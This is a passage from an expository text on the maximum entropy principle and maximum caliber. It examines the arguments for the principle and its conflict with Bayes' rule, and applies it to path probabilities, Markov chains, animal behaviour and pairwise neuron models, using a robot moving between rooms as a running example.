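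But someone still has to choose the weights. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called maximum entropy one step towards removing arbitrariness from prior probabilities, and proposed finding the weights from symmetry, on the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same probabilities. Physicists can often identify such symmetries in a gas. It is much less clear what symmetry an observer could use to decide whether a robot's building has three rooms or four. The argument therefore supports the method only for someone who already has a reason for choosing the reference distribution.

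### Consistency between calculations

Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, tried to derive the principle without starting from a measure of uncertainty. They argued that the derivation should start from what people want from a method of taking new information into account, whereas earlier arguments had started from what people want from a measure of information. They assumed that such a method maximises or minimises some unspecified function, and required that different ways of solving the same problem give the same answer. A journal published the work in 1980, and a correction followed in 1983.

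They turned the requirement into four axioms:

- *Uniqueness.* The method returns one answer.
- *Invariance.* The answer doesn't depend on the coordinates in which the observer describes the states. For a short list of rooms, this means that relabelling them changes nothing.
- *System independence.* For independent information about independent systems, the observer can work on each system separately or on all of them together.
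- *Subset independence.* If the information concerns only some of the states, the observer can revise the probabilities within that subset or work with the full distribution.

They proved that any function satisfying these axioms must have its maximum at the same distribution as the entropy.

A second robot shows how a contradiction can arise. It has an identical set of rooms in another building, and its average distance is also 0.6 metres. The two robots have nine joint states. Maximising the entropy over all nine gives each robot its original three probabilities, and the probability that both are in their two-metre rooms is 0.154 × 0.154, or 0.024.

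A rival rule minimises the sum of the squared probabilities. This also spreads probability out, and for one robot it gives the plausible-looking answer 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. When applied to the nine joint states, however, it makes it impossible for both robots to be in their two-metre rooms at once and raises each robot's charger probability from 0.533 to 0.540, even though nothing connects the two buildings. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) objects to rules of this family because they introduce biases that the data do not contain.

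Uffink's 1995 paper *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* concludes that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The axiom concerns independent systems. An observer who knows that the robots are independent can add this as a constraint and search only among joint distributions in which the probabilities multiply. The rival rule then gives each robot the probabilities 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, whether the observer treats the robots separately or together. An observer who doesn't know whether the robots are independent is not obviously required to conclude that they are.

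Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, trace the disagreement to one step. Shore and Johnson assumed that if the constraints contain no information about an interaction, the joint distribution must be a product. Yet a lack of information about a correlation is different from information that there is none. Without that assumption, they say, the axioms permit a whole family of functions, one for each positive number $s$:

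$$U_s(p) = \Bigl(\sum_x p(x)^s\Bigr)^{1/(1-s)}$$

Setting $s=2$ gives the sum-of-squares rule, and as $s$ approaches 1 the function approaches the exponential of Shannon's entropy. The family also covers two generalisations, the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, because each is an increasing function of $U_s$ and so has its maximum at the same distribution. For one robot, the choice of $s$ makes little difference to the charger probability, which is 0.563 for $s=\tfrac12$, 0.554 for $s=1$ and 0.533 for $s=2$.

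It can matter more in systems with strong correlations. Jizba and Korbel consider two quantum particles for which an experimenter knows the average of one joint measurement. When that average is between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximizing Shannon's entropy predicts that the particles are entangled (correlated in a specifically quantum way), even though a state with no entanglement fits the same average. Choosing $s$ of 2 or more avoids this false prediction. The product assumption implies that the effective number of states multiplies as systems are added. For example, three rooms give nine joint states for two robots and 27 for three. Ferro and colleagues treat a departure from this pattern as a general warning sign, and in many strongly correlated systems the number grows more slowly or more quickly.

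Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, accept the weaker axiom, with independence as an explicit constraint, and still arrive at Shannon's entropy. They first derive the same one-parameter family, then suppose that one system requires $s=2$ and an independent system requires $s=1$. An observer who treated the two jointly would have to use a single value of $s$, which could not reproduce both separate answers. All systems must therefore share one value, and it must be $s=1$ because all of equilibrium thermodynamics works with that value.

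This reply has two weak points. Its last step appeals to experience with physical systems, so the argument no longer rests on consistency alone. It also assumes that one entropy applies to everything, whereas Ferro and colleagues recommend choosing the entropy to suit the system. For two robots in separate buildings, Shannon's entropy is still the natural default, because it adds no correlation that the observer did not put in.

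Even an undisputed proof would not guarantee that an observer's conclusions about the robot are accurate, because calculations can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Shalizi remarks that, for a related set of axioms by the mathematician Imre Csiszár, none of the theorems guarantees accurate inferences.

### Counting the possible records

Boltzmann's counting gives an argument about what is likely to happen. Suppose an observer logs 100 visits by the robot, and the distances add up to 60 metres. A record lists the room for each visit in order. The total could come from 55 visits to the charger, 30 to the one-metre room and 15 to the two-metre room, which is as close to the maximum entropy probabilities as whole numbers allow. It could also come from 70, 0 and 30 visits to the same rooms. About 720 trillion times as many records match the first tally as the second.

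For large $n$, Boltzmann's approximation gives such ratios directly from the entropies. If $p^*$ is the maximum entropy distribution and $f$ is any other set of frequencies with the same average, then

$$\frac{\text{records with frequencies } f}{\text{records with frequencies } p^*} \approx e^{-n\,[H(p^*)-H(f)]}$$

The entropies here are 0.975 and 0.611 nats, so the approximation gives a ratio of about $e^{36}$ between the two tallies, compared with $e^{34}$ from the exact count.

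If we also assume that every record with the right total is equally probable, records with 51 to 59 visits to the charger have more than 96% of the probability. The probability is even more concentrated for longer records. With 10,000 visits, about 98% of it belongs to records in which the charger's share of visits is within half a percentage point of 55.4%.

Jaynes (1989), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, describes how he found the general result by accident. While rechecking an old computer program, he noticed that the number of observations times the shortfall in entropy was always half of chi-squared, a standard measure of how badly a model fits. Statisticians know how chi-squared varies by chance, so the relation can be used to calculate how far below the maximum a record's entropy is likely to be. For the robot, about 95% of 100-visit records have an entropy within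 0.02 nats of the maximum.

The premise of equal probability holds if the robot picks each room at random, with equal chances and independently of earlier visits. Real agents rarely behave like that. For example, a robot might be programmed to repeat a cycle of seven visits to its charger followed by three to the two-metre room. Every long record would show frequencies of 0.7, 0 and 0.3. The trillions of other records with the same average are irrelevant because this robot never produces them.

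Even a milder dependence between visits weakens the argument. If the robot chooses a room at random and then stays there for ten visits, 100 visits contain only ten choices. There are 1,260 ways to choose the charger six times and each other room twice, but only 120 ways to choose the charger seven times and the two-metre room three times. The first tally is therefore only about ten times as common as the second, instead of trillions of times.

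A modeller who knows how each visit depends on the last can correct the count by counting whole sequences of visits and excluding or down-weighting those the robot cannot easily produce. This requires knowing more than the average distance. Without that knowledge, the count describes a robot that wanders at random and happens to have covered 60 metres.

### A guarantee for the forecaster

The fourth argument holds even if the robot isn't random. A forecaster announces a probability for each room, and then someone checks where the robot is. The forecaster's penalty, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the robot's actual room. It is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

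With the maximum entropy forecast, the losses are 0.591 nats if the robot is at its charger, 1.231 if it is one metre away and 1.871 if it is two metres away. Each metre adds 0.640, the multiplier. The average loss therefore depends only on the average distance:

$$0.591 + 0.640\times 0.6 = 0.975\ \text{nats}$$

The forecast has the same expected loss under any true distribution with an average of 0.6 metres, whether the probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, or 0.7, 0 and 0.3, or anything in between. That loss equals the entropy of the forecast.

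The maximum entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss. A forecaster who announces 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25 expects to lose only 0.717 nats if the true distribution is 0.7, 0 and 0.3, but 1.554 if it is 0.4, 0.6 and 0. If the true distribution is the maximum entropy one, any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.975. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid developed this argument in 2004 as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who chooses the true distribution. The maximum entropy distribution is both the forecaster's safest choice and the opponent's most damaging one.

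One may object that the robot isn't an opponent, so a forecaster with some idea of how robots behave might sensibly accept a bad result in an unlikely case in exchange for good results in the likely ones. The guarantee is also modest. If the robot's true probabilities are 0.7, 0 and 0.3, a forecaster who knew them would lose 0.611 nats per visit on average, which is 0.364 nats less than someone using the maximum entropy forecast.

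The safest forecast also depends on the penalty. If the forecaster instead loses the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happens, counting the actual room as one and the others as zero, the safest forecast is 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which is also what the sum-of-squares rule gives. A different penalty can therefore favour a rival to Shannon's entropy. Log loss is a reasonable default because it measures the length of message needed to record the robot's position with a code designed for the forecast, and because it depends only on the probability given to the room where the robot actually was. Someone with a particular decision to make may still have reason to use another loss.

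This argument assumes less about the agent than the other three do. Its main factual premise is that the long-run average is 0.6 metres. A small error in that figure does limited harm. If the true average is 0.7 metres, for example, the expected loss rises to 1.039 nats.

### From a measured average to an expected one

In practice, observers usually set the expected value equal to the average of some past measurements. Critics call this step the constraint rule.

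Jaynes's best-known example is a die with a reported average of 4.5 over many rolls, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Maximizing entropy gives the faces from one to six probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, each about 1.45 times the one before. The choice of entropy has more effect here than it had for the robot. Under the sum-of-squares rule, the probability of rolling a one is only 0.024, less than half the maximum-entropy value.

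The constraint rule uses the average of the rolls but not the number of rolls. If a die were rolled only twice and came up four and five, the average would also be 4.5, and the rule would still give a six a probability of 0.347, although two ordinary rolls are little reason to think the die is loaded.

Caticha, in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008), accepts substituting the sample average for the expected value when the sample is very large, because the law of large numbers makes the two nearly equal. He also gives a partial defence for physics that applies even when nobody knows the expected energy. Maximising entropy with energy as the constraint gives the correct family of thermal distributions, so energy is the right quantity to constrain, though which value to use is a separate question. Nobody has shown that distance from the charger is the right quantity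 to constrain for the robot.

*The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) offers a different defence, treating the constraint rule as a requirement that a distribution used to predict future measurements also agree with past ones. It applies this rule to the results of single measurements and objects to the common practice of treating them as sample averages. This approach avoids confusing data with expectations, but it doesn't help someone whose only information is the average of a log.

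A comment on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out that standard ways of learning from data don't obey the constraint rule. Laplace's rule of succession, for instance, adds one imaginary sighting of each possibility to the record. After 100 sightings of the robot with a total of 60 metres, it gives an expected distance of 63/103, or 0.612 metres, while the observed average is 0.6. The difference shrinks as the record grows but never disappears. Uffink's 1996 paper, *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds that other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities, and that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating depends crucially on which one is used.

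### The conflict with Bayes' rule

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published the best-known version of this conflict in 1971. The three rooms are enough to show how it works. Before learning the average distance, an observer who uses maximum entropy gives each room a probability of one third. After learning it, the observer gives the one-metre room a probability of

$$p(1) = \frac{r}{1+r+r^2}$$

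where $r$ depends on the average. By the ordinary rules of probability, the observer's initial probability for the one-metre room should equal the average of the probabilities that the observer might hold after learning the distance, weighted by how likely each result seemed. That average has to come to one third.

But $p(1)$ equals one third only when $r=1$, which means an average of exactly one metre. For any other average it is smaller, for example 0.292 at 0.6 or 1.4 metres and 0.084 at 0.1 metres. Quantities that never exceed one third can average one third only if they all equal it. The observer must therefore have been certain from the start that the average distance would be one metre, which is absurd for someone who claimed to know nothing about it.

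A defender can argue that "the expected distance is 0.6 metres" didn't need a prior probability because it describes the observer's probabilities, not the robot itself, as "the robot is at its charger" does. This avoids the contradiction but leaves it unclear how anyone could discover the expected distance by watching the robot.

Caticha and Giffin answer the general charge that maximum entropy is incompatible with Bayes' rule by deriving the rule from it. Suppose the robot runs either a stay-at-home program, which keeps it at its charger 80% of the time, or a roaming program, which keeps it there 20% of the time, and the observer thinks the two equally probable. The joint probability of being at the charger is 0.4 with the first program and 0.1 with the second. Seeing the robot at its charger rules out the cases in which it is elsewhere. Maximum entropy leaves the relative probabilities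 of the remaining cases unchanged, as it does for any definite fact. The ratio stays at four to one, so the stay-at-home program now has a probability of 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires. If a blurred camera image makes the observer only 90% certain that the robot is at its charger, the same calculation gives 0.74, in agreement with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of Bayes' rule.

This shows that the two methods agree when the constraint is a direct observation of the data, but not what to do with a measured average. In that case, we can apply Bayes' rule to the whole record instead of treating the average as a constraint. Suppose all records of 100 visits are equally probable at the start, and we then learn that the distances total 60 metres. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.553, 0.294 and 0.153 for the robot's room on any one of those visits. Maximum entropy gives 0.554,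 0.292 and 0.154, all within 0.002 of those values.

Those figures describe the visits already in the record. For visit 101, the same observer must still assign each room a probability of one third, because when all records are equally probable, each visit is independent of the others and past visits give no information about the next. Jaynes called a reasoner with these starting probabilities a "poorly informed robot". To predict the next visit from earlier ones, an observer has to start with probabilities that allow learning, and the prediction then depends on which starting probabilities the observer uses.

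An observer could treat every possible set of three room probabilities as equally plausible. If they then learn only that the average over a very long record is 0.6 metres, their probabilities for the next visit are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. These happen to be close to the maximum entropy values, but the two approaches give very different predictions for the next thousand visits. This observer thinks the robot's long-run share of time in the two-metre room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, while the counting argument makes any share far from 0.154 extremely improbable.

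### A shortcut for special conditions

Shalizi argues that maximum entropy works as a shortcut for exact probability calculations under special conditions, but is not justified as a general logic of inference. He bases this on Sanov's theorem, which gives the probability that frequencies in a large sample deviate from the probabilities that generated them. For Boltzmann's urn, the theorem implies that very large samples with the required averages almost always have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution. This justifies using the method for processes that resemble the urn.

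Shalizi also argues that a physicist has measured only a few large-scale quantities and can't see individual molecules, whereas a data analyst usually has every observation. With a full log of the robot's rooms, the analyst could constrain the frequency of every room, and the maximum entropy distribution would just be those frequencies. An analyst who constrains only the average distance is assuming that the rest of the log doesn't matter. That may be a good assumption about the robot, but it doesn't follow from logic alone.

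His other complaint is that the method only returns distributions from exponential families, while many real distributions have other forms. One can make it return any desired distribution by constraining the average of that distribution's logarithm. But then the method is compatible with any result, and the choice of constraint alone determines which one it gives.

A model that matches the observed average can even give the observed behaviour almost no probability. Shalizi's example is a class of random network models in which a typical network has either very few links or very many. If a modeller observes a network with a middling number of links and adjusts such a model until its average matches, the model will still almost never produce a network like the one observed. Similarly, a robot that is always either at its charger or in the two-metre room has an average position between the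 two, where it never is.

Shalizi's view fits the counting argument well and explains why the method succeeds for gases. But it doesn't refute the forecaster's guarantee, which holds for any robot with the right average, however that average arose. The guarantee only limits losses, so it gives no reason to believe that the three probabilities are close to the truth.

### Wolf's dice

Jaynes replied to critics that a failed prediction means that a constraint is missing, and that the pattern of errors can help to identify it. In a 1978 review of the method, he supported this with data from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and recorded every result. *Wolf's Dice* reproduces the data.

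The white die averaged 3.598, a little above the 3.5 of a fair die. Jaynes first used this average as the only constraint and then added a second one:

| Face | Wolf's frequency | Fitted to the average | Fitted to the average and the share of threes and fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
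| 5 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.193 |

The first constraint, the average, has a physical explanation. The maker hollows out the spots, so the side with six spots is lighter than the side with one, and the die lands slightly more often with the six on top. But a distribution constrained only by the average fits the data badly. Its chi-squared is 199, compared with 271 for a fair die, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 10. Most of the error is in the threes and fours, which came up much less often than this distribution predicts.

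Three and four are on opposite faces. Jaynes reasoned that a die-maker can easily cut two dimensions to the same length but may get the third slightly wrong. A die that is a little too long from the three to the four will land on those faces less often. Adding a constraint on how often they come up reduces chi-squared to 9.4. Fitting two averages leaves three degrees of freedom, so chance would produce a misfit that large only about one time in forty. Jaynes had originally argued for five degrees of freedom, which makes the fit look better, but later admitted that he had concocted that argument hastily.

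The example supports his reply because the failed prediction pointed to two particular faces, which suggested a manufacturing defect that someone could check with calipers. But Jaynes could see the failure only because Wolf had recorded all 20,000 rolls. An observer who had kept only the average would have had the first set of fitted probabilities and no sign that they were wrong.

We can know that a constraint is missing without knowing which one to add. A die has six faces, so five independent averages will fit its frequencies exactly, whatever the rolls were. Jaynes stopped at two constraints, each with a physical cause he could name.

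## From single states to sequences of behaviour

Rolls of a die are independent, so Jaynes could ignore the order of Wolf's 20,000 rolls. The order of an animal's behaviours usually matters. Suppose a sensor records once a second whether an animal is moving or resting, and the animal moves half the time. Like the robot's three probabilities, a distribution over these two states leaves out how often the animal changes from one to the other.

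To describe the order, the modeller assigns probabilities to *paths* instead of states. A path is a whole sequence of states, such as moving, moving, resting, moving. There are 16 paths of four observations and about $10^{30}$ paths of a hundred. If $P(\gamma)$ is the probability of path $\gamma$ and $Q(\gamma)$ is its probability in a reference distribution over paths, the *path entropy* relative to $Q$ is

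$$H(P\,|\,Q) = -\sum_\gamma P(\gamma)\ln\frac{P(\gamma)}{Q(\gamma)}$$

A constraint is now the average of some quantity $F_k(\gamma)$ that has a value for each path, such as the number of times the animal switches between moving and resting. Maximising the path entropy works exactly as it did for states and gives

$$P(\gamma) = \frac{Q(\gamma)\,e^{-\sum_k\lambda_k F_k(\gamma)}}{Z}$$

This extension, proposed by Jaynes, is called *maximum caliber*. According to *Screening by changes in stereotypical behavior during cell motility*, the name refers to a pipe's caliber, or internal diameter, which affects how fast liquid flows through it. *Maximum Caliber* (Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of road traffic. Someone who knows only a few averages, such as how many cars drive from Chicago to New York each year, can estimate the flow along every road.

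### Why neighbouring steps give a Markov chain

Nobody can list $10^{30}$ paths one by one, but many constraints make this unnecessary. Suppose each $F_k$ adds up a function of two neighbouring states along the path $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$F_k(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f_k(x_t,x_{t+1})$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so with a uniform reference distribution the probability of a path is a product of one weight per step:

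$$P(\gamma)\propto\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} w(x_t,x_{t+1}),\qquad w(x,y)=e^{-\sum_k\lambda_k f_k(x,y)}$$

Now suppose an observer has watched the system up to time $t$, when it is in state $x$, and wants the probability that the next state is $y$. This means adding up all the paths that begin with the observed past and continue through $y$, then dividing by the total for all possible next states. The weights of the past steps are the same in both sums, so they cancel. If $R(y)$ is the total weight of all the ways to continue from $y$ to the end, what remains is

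$$P(y\,|\,x_0,\dots,x_{t-1},x) = \frac{w(x,y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}w(x,y')\,R(y')}$$

The right-hand side contains the present state $x$ but none of the earlier ones. A process with this property is a *Markov chain*.

$R(y)$ depends on how many steps are left, so the transition probabilities can drift near the end of the path. Ge, Pressé and colleagues (2011), in *Markov processes follow from the principle of Maximum Caliber*, make them the same at every step by requiring the distribution for paths of $T$ steps to agree with the first $T$ steps of the distribution for paths of $T+1$. They also show that if the constraints concern only single states, such as the time spent in each, the steps are independent, so knowing the present state doesn't help to predict the next one.

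Ge and colleagues trace the idea of maximising path entropy to a 1967 paper by Filyukov and Karpov, who assumed a Markov chain from the start. In the later derivation, the chain follows from the constraints. This explains why Markov chains are a natural first model, but it does not show whether a particular animal has a memory, because an observer who records only pairs of consecutive behaviours will get a memoryless chain for any animal.

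### An animal that moves or rests

The sensor's record shows that the animal moves half the time and switches between moving and resting in 10% of steps. Take all sequences as equally probable in the reference distribution. The function $f$ is one for a switch and zero otherwise, so staying has weight 1 and switching has weight $e^{-\lambda}$. The two states have equally heavy continuations, because swapping "moving" and "resting" throughout a path leaves the number of switches unchanged. $R$ therefore cancels, and

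$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}}{1+e^{-\lambda}} = 0.1,\qquad e^{-\lambda}=\tfrac19,\qquad \lambda = \ln 9 = 2.197$$

The animal keeps its state with probability 0.9 and changes it with probability 0.1. The constraint on the share of time spent moving is already satisfied, so its multiplier is zero. Each switch in place of a stay makes a path one ninth as probable. Moving in all four observations has a probability of 0.3645, while moving, resting, moving, resting has a probability of 0.0005.

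Aguilera, Igarashi and Shimazaki (2022), in *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of the asymmetric Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, show that the path entropy of such a chain is the entropy of the first state plus, for each later step, the entropy that remains once the previous state is known. Here every step contributes

$$-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1 = 0.325\ \text{nats}$$

If the observer knew only that the animal moves half the time, each step would be like a fair coin toss, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Over a hundred steps from a known starting state, the chain is about as uncertain as a choice among $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ equally likely sequences, compared with $10^{30}$ for the coin tosses.

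The observer can also check the chain's predictions that spells of moving or resting should last ten steps on average, and that 12% of them should last more than twenty. A wind-up toy that always moves for ten steps and then rests for ten has the same two averages, but all of its spells last exactly ten steps, when only 4% should under the chain. A list of the toy's spell lengths would therefore show that the model is missing a constraint.

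In *An equivalence between a Maximum Caliber analysis of two-state kinetics*, Marzen, Wu and colleagues (2010) used the same two constraints for a particle that jumps between two wells. They noticed that the result has the form of the one-dimensional Ising model, a physics model of a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Moments in time take the place of positions in the row. The multiplier on switching acts like the coupling between neighbours, and the multiplier on time spent in one state acts like an outside magnetic field.

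Their formulas also show how much the second multiplier depends on the first. Suppose another animal moves 20% of the time. If the observer knows nothing else, each moving step makes a path a quarter as probable as a resting step would. If the observer also knows that the animal switches in 10% of steps, this factor rises to 0.8. The animal is just as inactive as before, but a small weighting towards rest has a large effect because each state tends to persist.

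### Known physics and possible moves

The reference distribution $Q$ represents what the modeller knows about paths before considering the measured averages. If a path is impossible, $Q$ gives it zero probability, and no multiplier can change that. For example, suppose the robot's three rooms lie in a line, with the one-metre room between the charger and the two-metre room. $Q$ excludes direct jumps between the two ends, and the constraints adjust the probabilities of the remaining moves.

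Dixit and colleagues describe a case in which the observer needs to know only how much time a system spends in each state and one overall rate of movement. If the observer also assumes that the system goes from any state to another as often as it comes back, maximum caliber gives a rate of moving from $a$ to $b$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_b/p_a}$. With the robot's earlier probabilities of 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, it would move from the one-metre room towards the charger 1.9 times as often as away from it. Researchers have confirmed the square-root relation for small peptides and genetic networks, but a robot on a fixed patrol route would violate the assumption of equal movement in both directions.

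More detailed physics can enter in the same way. Luiz, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic dynamics from maximum entropy in action space*, group a particle's paths by their action, a quantity that in mechanics is usually smallest for the path a body actually takes. They calculate how many paths have each value of the action from random collisions with surrounding molecules, and use this as their reference distribution. Constraining only the average action then gives ordinary Brownian motion, the jittering of a small particle in a fluid. Because the reference distribution already accounts for the collisions, the result doesn't show that the average action alone is enough to derive Brownian motion.

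*Maximum entropy for dynamic processes on networks* (Abadi and Ruzzenenti, 2025) relies even more on assumed rules. Its networks have ten nodes, each of which is empty or holds an individual. At each step the process picks a link at random, regardless of what its nodes contain, and a fixed table gives the probability of each outcome for the pair. Different tables represent an epidemic, predators and prey, and a population limited by competition. The paper uses maximum caliber to derive from these rules the probability that a node is in one state and then in another, and the formula matches simulations of all three processes on three kinds of network.

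However, the formula requires the probabilities for pairs of nodes, which require those for three nodes, and so on up to the whole network. Treating the nodes as independent avoids this, and it reproduces standard equations of population growth if every node is linked to every other. On the ten-node networks, this approximation follows the simulations at first and then departs from them, abruptly in the competition model. Since the simulations obey the rules that went into the formula, the agreement confirms the derivation but is not evidence that animals or epidemics follow those rules.

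### Longer memory

An observer can test whether a chain is adequate by measuring how much knowing more of the past reduces uncertainty about the next state. *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence* (Leighton and Lynn, 2025) defines $h_0$ as the entropy of the next state given no history, $h_1$ as its entropy given the present state, $h_2$ as its entropy given the present state and the one before it, and so on. For the move-or-rest chain, $h_0$ is 0.693 nats and all the others are 0.325, so states before the present one add no information about the next.

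Leighton and Lynn applied this measure to 45 fruit flies that an earlier experiment had recorded 100 times a second for several days each. They classed the behaviour as active or inactive, much like the example. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the flies' behaviour looked almost like a Markov chain, because they hardly ever switched within a step. With longer steps, the older states became more useful. Memory beyond one step was strongest at about 7 seconds, and they could detect it as far back as 16 minutes. Whether a Markov chain seems to fit can therefore depend on the time step.

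A modeller who finds such memory has to add constraints that connect more distant moments. If each constraint spans three consecutive states, the same derivation makes the next state depend on the last two states instead of one, and longer spans add more past states. The number of constraints grows quickly with the span. *Inverse Ising problem for one-dimensional chains with arbitrary finite-range couplings* (2011) gives about $2^R$ independent correlations for a two-state sequence with interactions of every kind over $R$ steps, which is about a thousand for ten steps and a million for twenty.

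Constraining only pairs of moments requires fewer numbers, one for each time gap. Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior*, did this for 59 walking flies. They sorted 123 types of behaviour into two groups, one of fairly fast movements and one of walking and idling, and measured time in changes of behaviour. In a Markov chain fitted to the two groups, correlations fade with a time constant of about eight changes, whereas the measured correlations persist for about a thousand. Each time the researchers matched correlations over a longer gap, they needed further multipliers, and they found no gap in their data beyond which this stopped.

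The multipliers fell roughly as the inverse square of the gap. Alba and colleagues used this rule to fit a model with a single adjustable strength. Its predictions of a fly's state at one moment agreed well with the data, except when the fly was nearly certain to be in one state. These predictions used the states both before and after that moment, so they are not forecasts. The flies were in the fast-movement group about 71% of the time, yet the multiplier for this imbalance was only about a hundredth of what it would be if the steps were independent. It can be this small because persistence amplifies its effect, as with the animal that moves 20% of the time.

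### Constraints at particular times

So far the averages have applied to the whole path. An observer may instead know something about one moment, for example that the moving-or-resting animal will be at rest when a recording ends. This rules out the paths that end in movement. For an animal that is moving now, this changes the probability of switching at the next step:

| Steps left in the recording | Probability that a moving animal switches to rest |
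|---|---|
| 20 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 |

The calculation started from a chain with a constant switching probability of 0.1. Discarding the paths with the wrong ending is enough to make the animal appear to hurry towards rest as the deadline approaches. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) describes the continuous version, called a Brownian bridge. A randomly diffusing particle that must finish at a given point behaves as if a force were pulling it there, with an average velocity equal to the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. If the observer knows how a large group of particles is spread out at the start and at the end, the same method gives the most probable way for the group to move from one arrangement to the other.

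In these examples, information about the end changes the probabilities of earlier steps. That is reasonable for reconstructing a past recording, but not for modelling a process in which each step depends only on what has already happened. Aguilera and colleagues therefore maximise the entropy one step at a time and require that extending a path does not change the probabilities of the shorter path. The constraints can still differ from step to step. If they do, the multipliers differ too, and the result is a Markov chain with changing transition probabilities.

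A simpler approach applies maximum entropy separately at each moment rather than to whole paths. For instance, if 20% of a group of animals are moving at noon and 80% at dusk, the multiplier on moving goes from 1.386 to −1.386. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (Chung, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) presents Edwin, a program named after Edwin Jaynes that looks for a few such multipliers and short equations for how they change. It also finds the functions to constrain, which the modeller had to choose in earlier methods.

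In a simulation of 70 particles that stick together in clusters, Edwin replaced 70 linked equations with one. The function it found was the size of a cluster, and the single multiplier $Z$ changed at a rate proportional to $-Z^2$, so the typical cluster grows in proportion to time. It also estimated the frequency of a simulated neuron population's rhythm as 0.9488, against a true value of 0.9487. Neural networks that compress data reproduced the measurements about as accurately, but with many more parameters and without showing what their compressed variables meant. Most of the tests used simulated systems, and the modeller still has to supply the terms from which Edwin builds its equations.

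This approach describes how a group divides among the states at each moment, but not what any one member does next. The fitted multipliers would be the same whether the animals moving at dusk included all of those that were moving at noon or none of them.

### Agent and surroundings as one system

The moving-or-resting record doesn't show why the animal starts or stops moving. It might start because it is hungry or because someone has opened its cage. The modeller can add the cage door to the state, but maximum caliber then treats a change in the door the same way as a change in the animal. The method describes joint sequences of events without dividing them into the agent's actions and the world's responses.

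This can give wrong answers about the agent. Suppose a robot can press a button to open a door. In the reference distribution, the robot presses it half the time, and the latch works on half of those presses. If the robot doesn't press, the door stays shut. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Reference probability | Probability if the door opens in 40% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Robot presses, door opens | 0.25 | 0.40 |
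| Robot presses, door stays shut | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Robot doesn't press | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If we know that the door opens in 40% of trials, maximum entropy inference raises the probability of a press to 0.6 and the probability that a press works to two thirds. More frequent presses account for part of the extra openings, and a more reliable latch accounts for the rest. This is sensible if the figure for the latch was only a guess. But if an engineer has tested the latch and found that it works half the time, the robot must be pressing the button in 80% of trials.

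A uniform reference distribution would cause the same trouble as the divided room. The model would predict that the robot presses the button two thirds of the time, only because a press can end in two ways. Here the modeller can set how often the latch works by adding its success rate as a constraint. Causal entropy builds the separation between the agent's choices and the latch's behaviour into the method, because it counts only the uncertainty in the agent's actions given what has happened before each one.

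For some systems the missing split does no harm. Blumenthal and colleagues show that maximum caliber changes the reference paths of a randomly moving particle in the same way as a controller that pushes the particle and is penalised in proportion to the square of the push. They add that one can roughly interpret the multipliers as rewards. The equivalence holds because the push adds directly to the particle's motion, so a controller could produce the whole change without altering the random disturbances. The robot has no such influence over the latch, and can only decide whether to press the button.

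## Descriptions of neurons, flocks and other living groups

The animal that moves or rests has only two states, but a hundred neurons that each fire or stay silent have about $10^{30}$ joint states. No recording is long enough to show how often each one occurs. An hour contains only 180,000 windows of 20 milliseconds. But an hour is often long enough to measure how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires in the same window, which for 100 neurons makes 5,050 averages.

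### The pairwise model

Let $x_i$ be one if unit $i$ is active and zero if it is silent. The average of $x_i$ is then the share of windows in which that unit is active, and the average of $x_ix_j$ is the share in which both units are. With these averages as constraints and a uniform reference distribution, the general solution becomes

$$P(x) = \frac1Z\exp\Bigl(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}J_{ij}x_ix_j\Bigr)$$

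This is the *pairwise model*. The multipliers $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$, called biases and couplings, are defined with the opposite sign from earlier multipliers, so a positive coupling makes joint activity more probable. The formula is that of the Ising model, as it was for the particle that jumps between two wells, but here the units are observed at the same moment instead of one after another. Without the pair constraints there are no couplings, and the units are independent.

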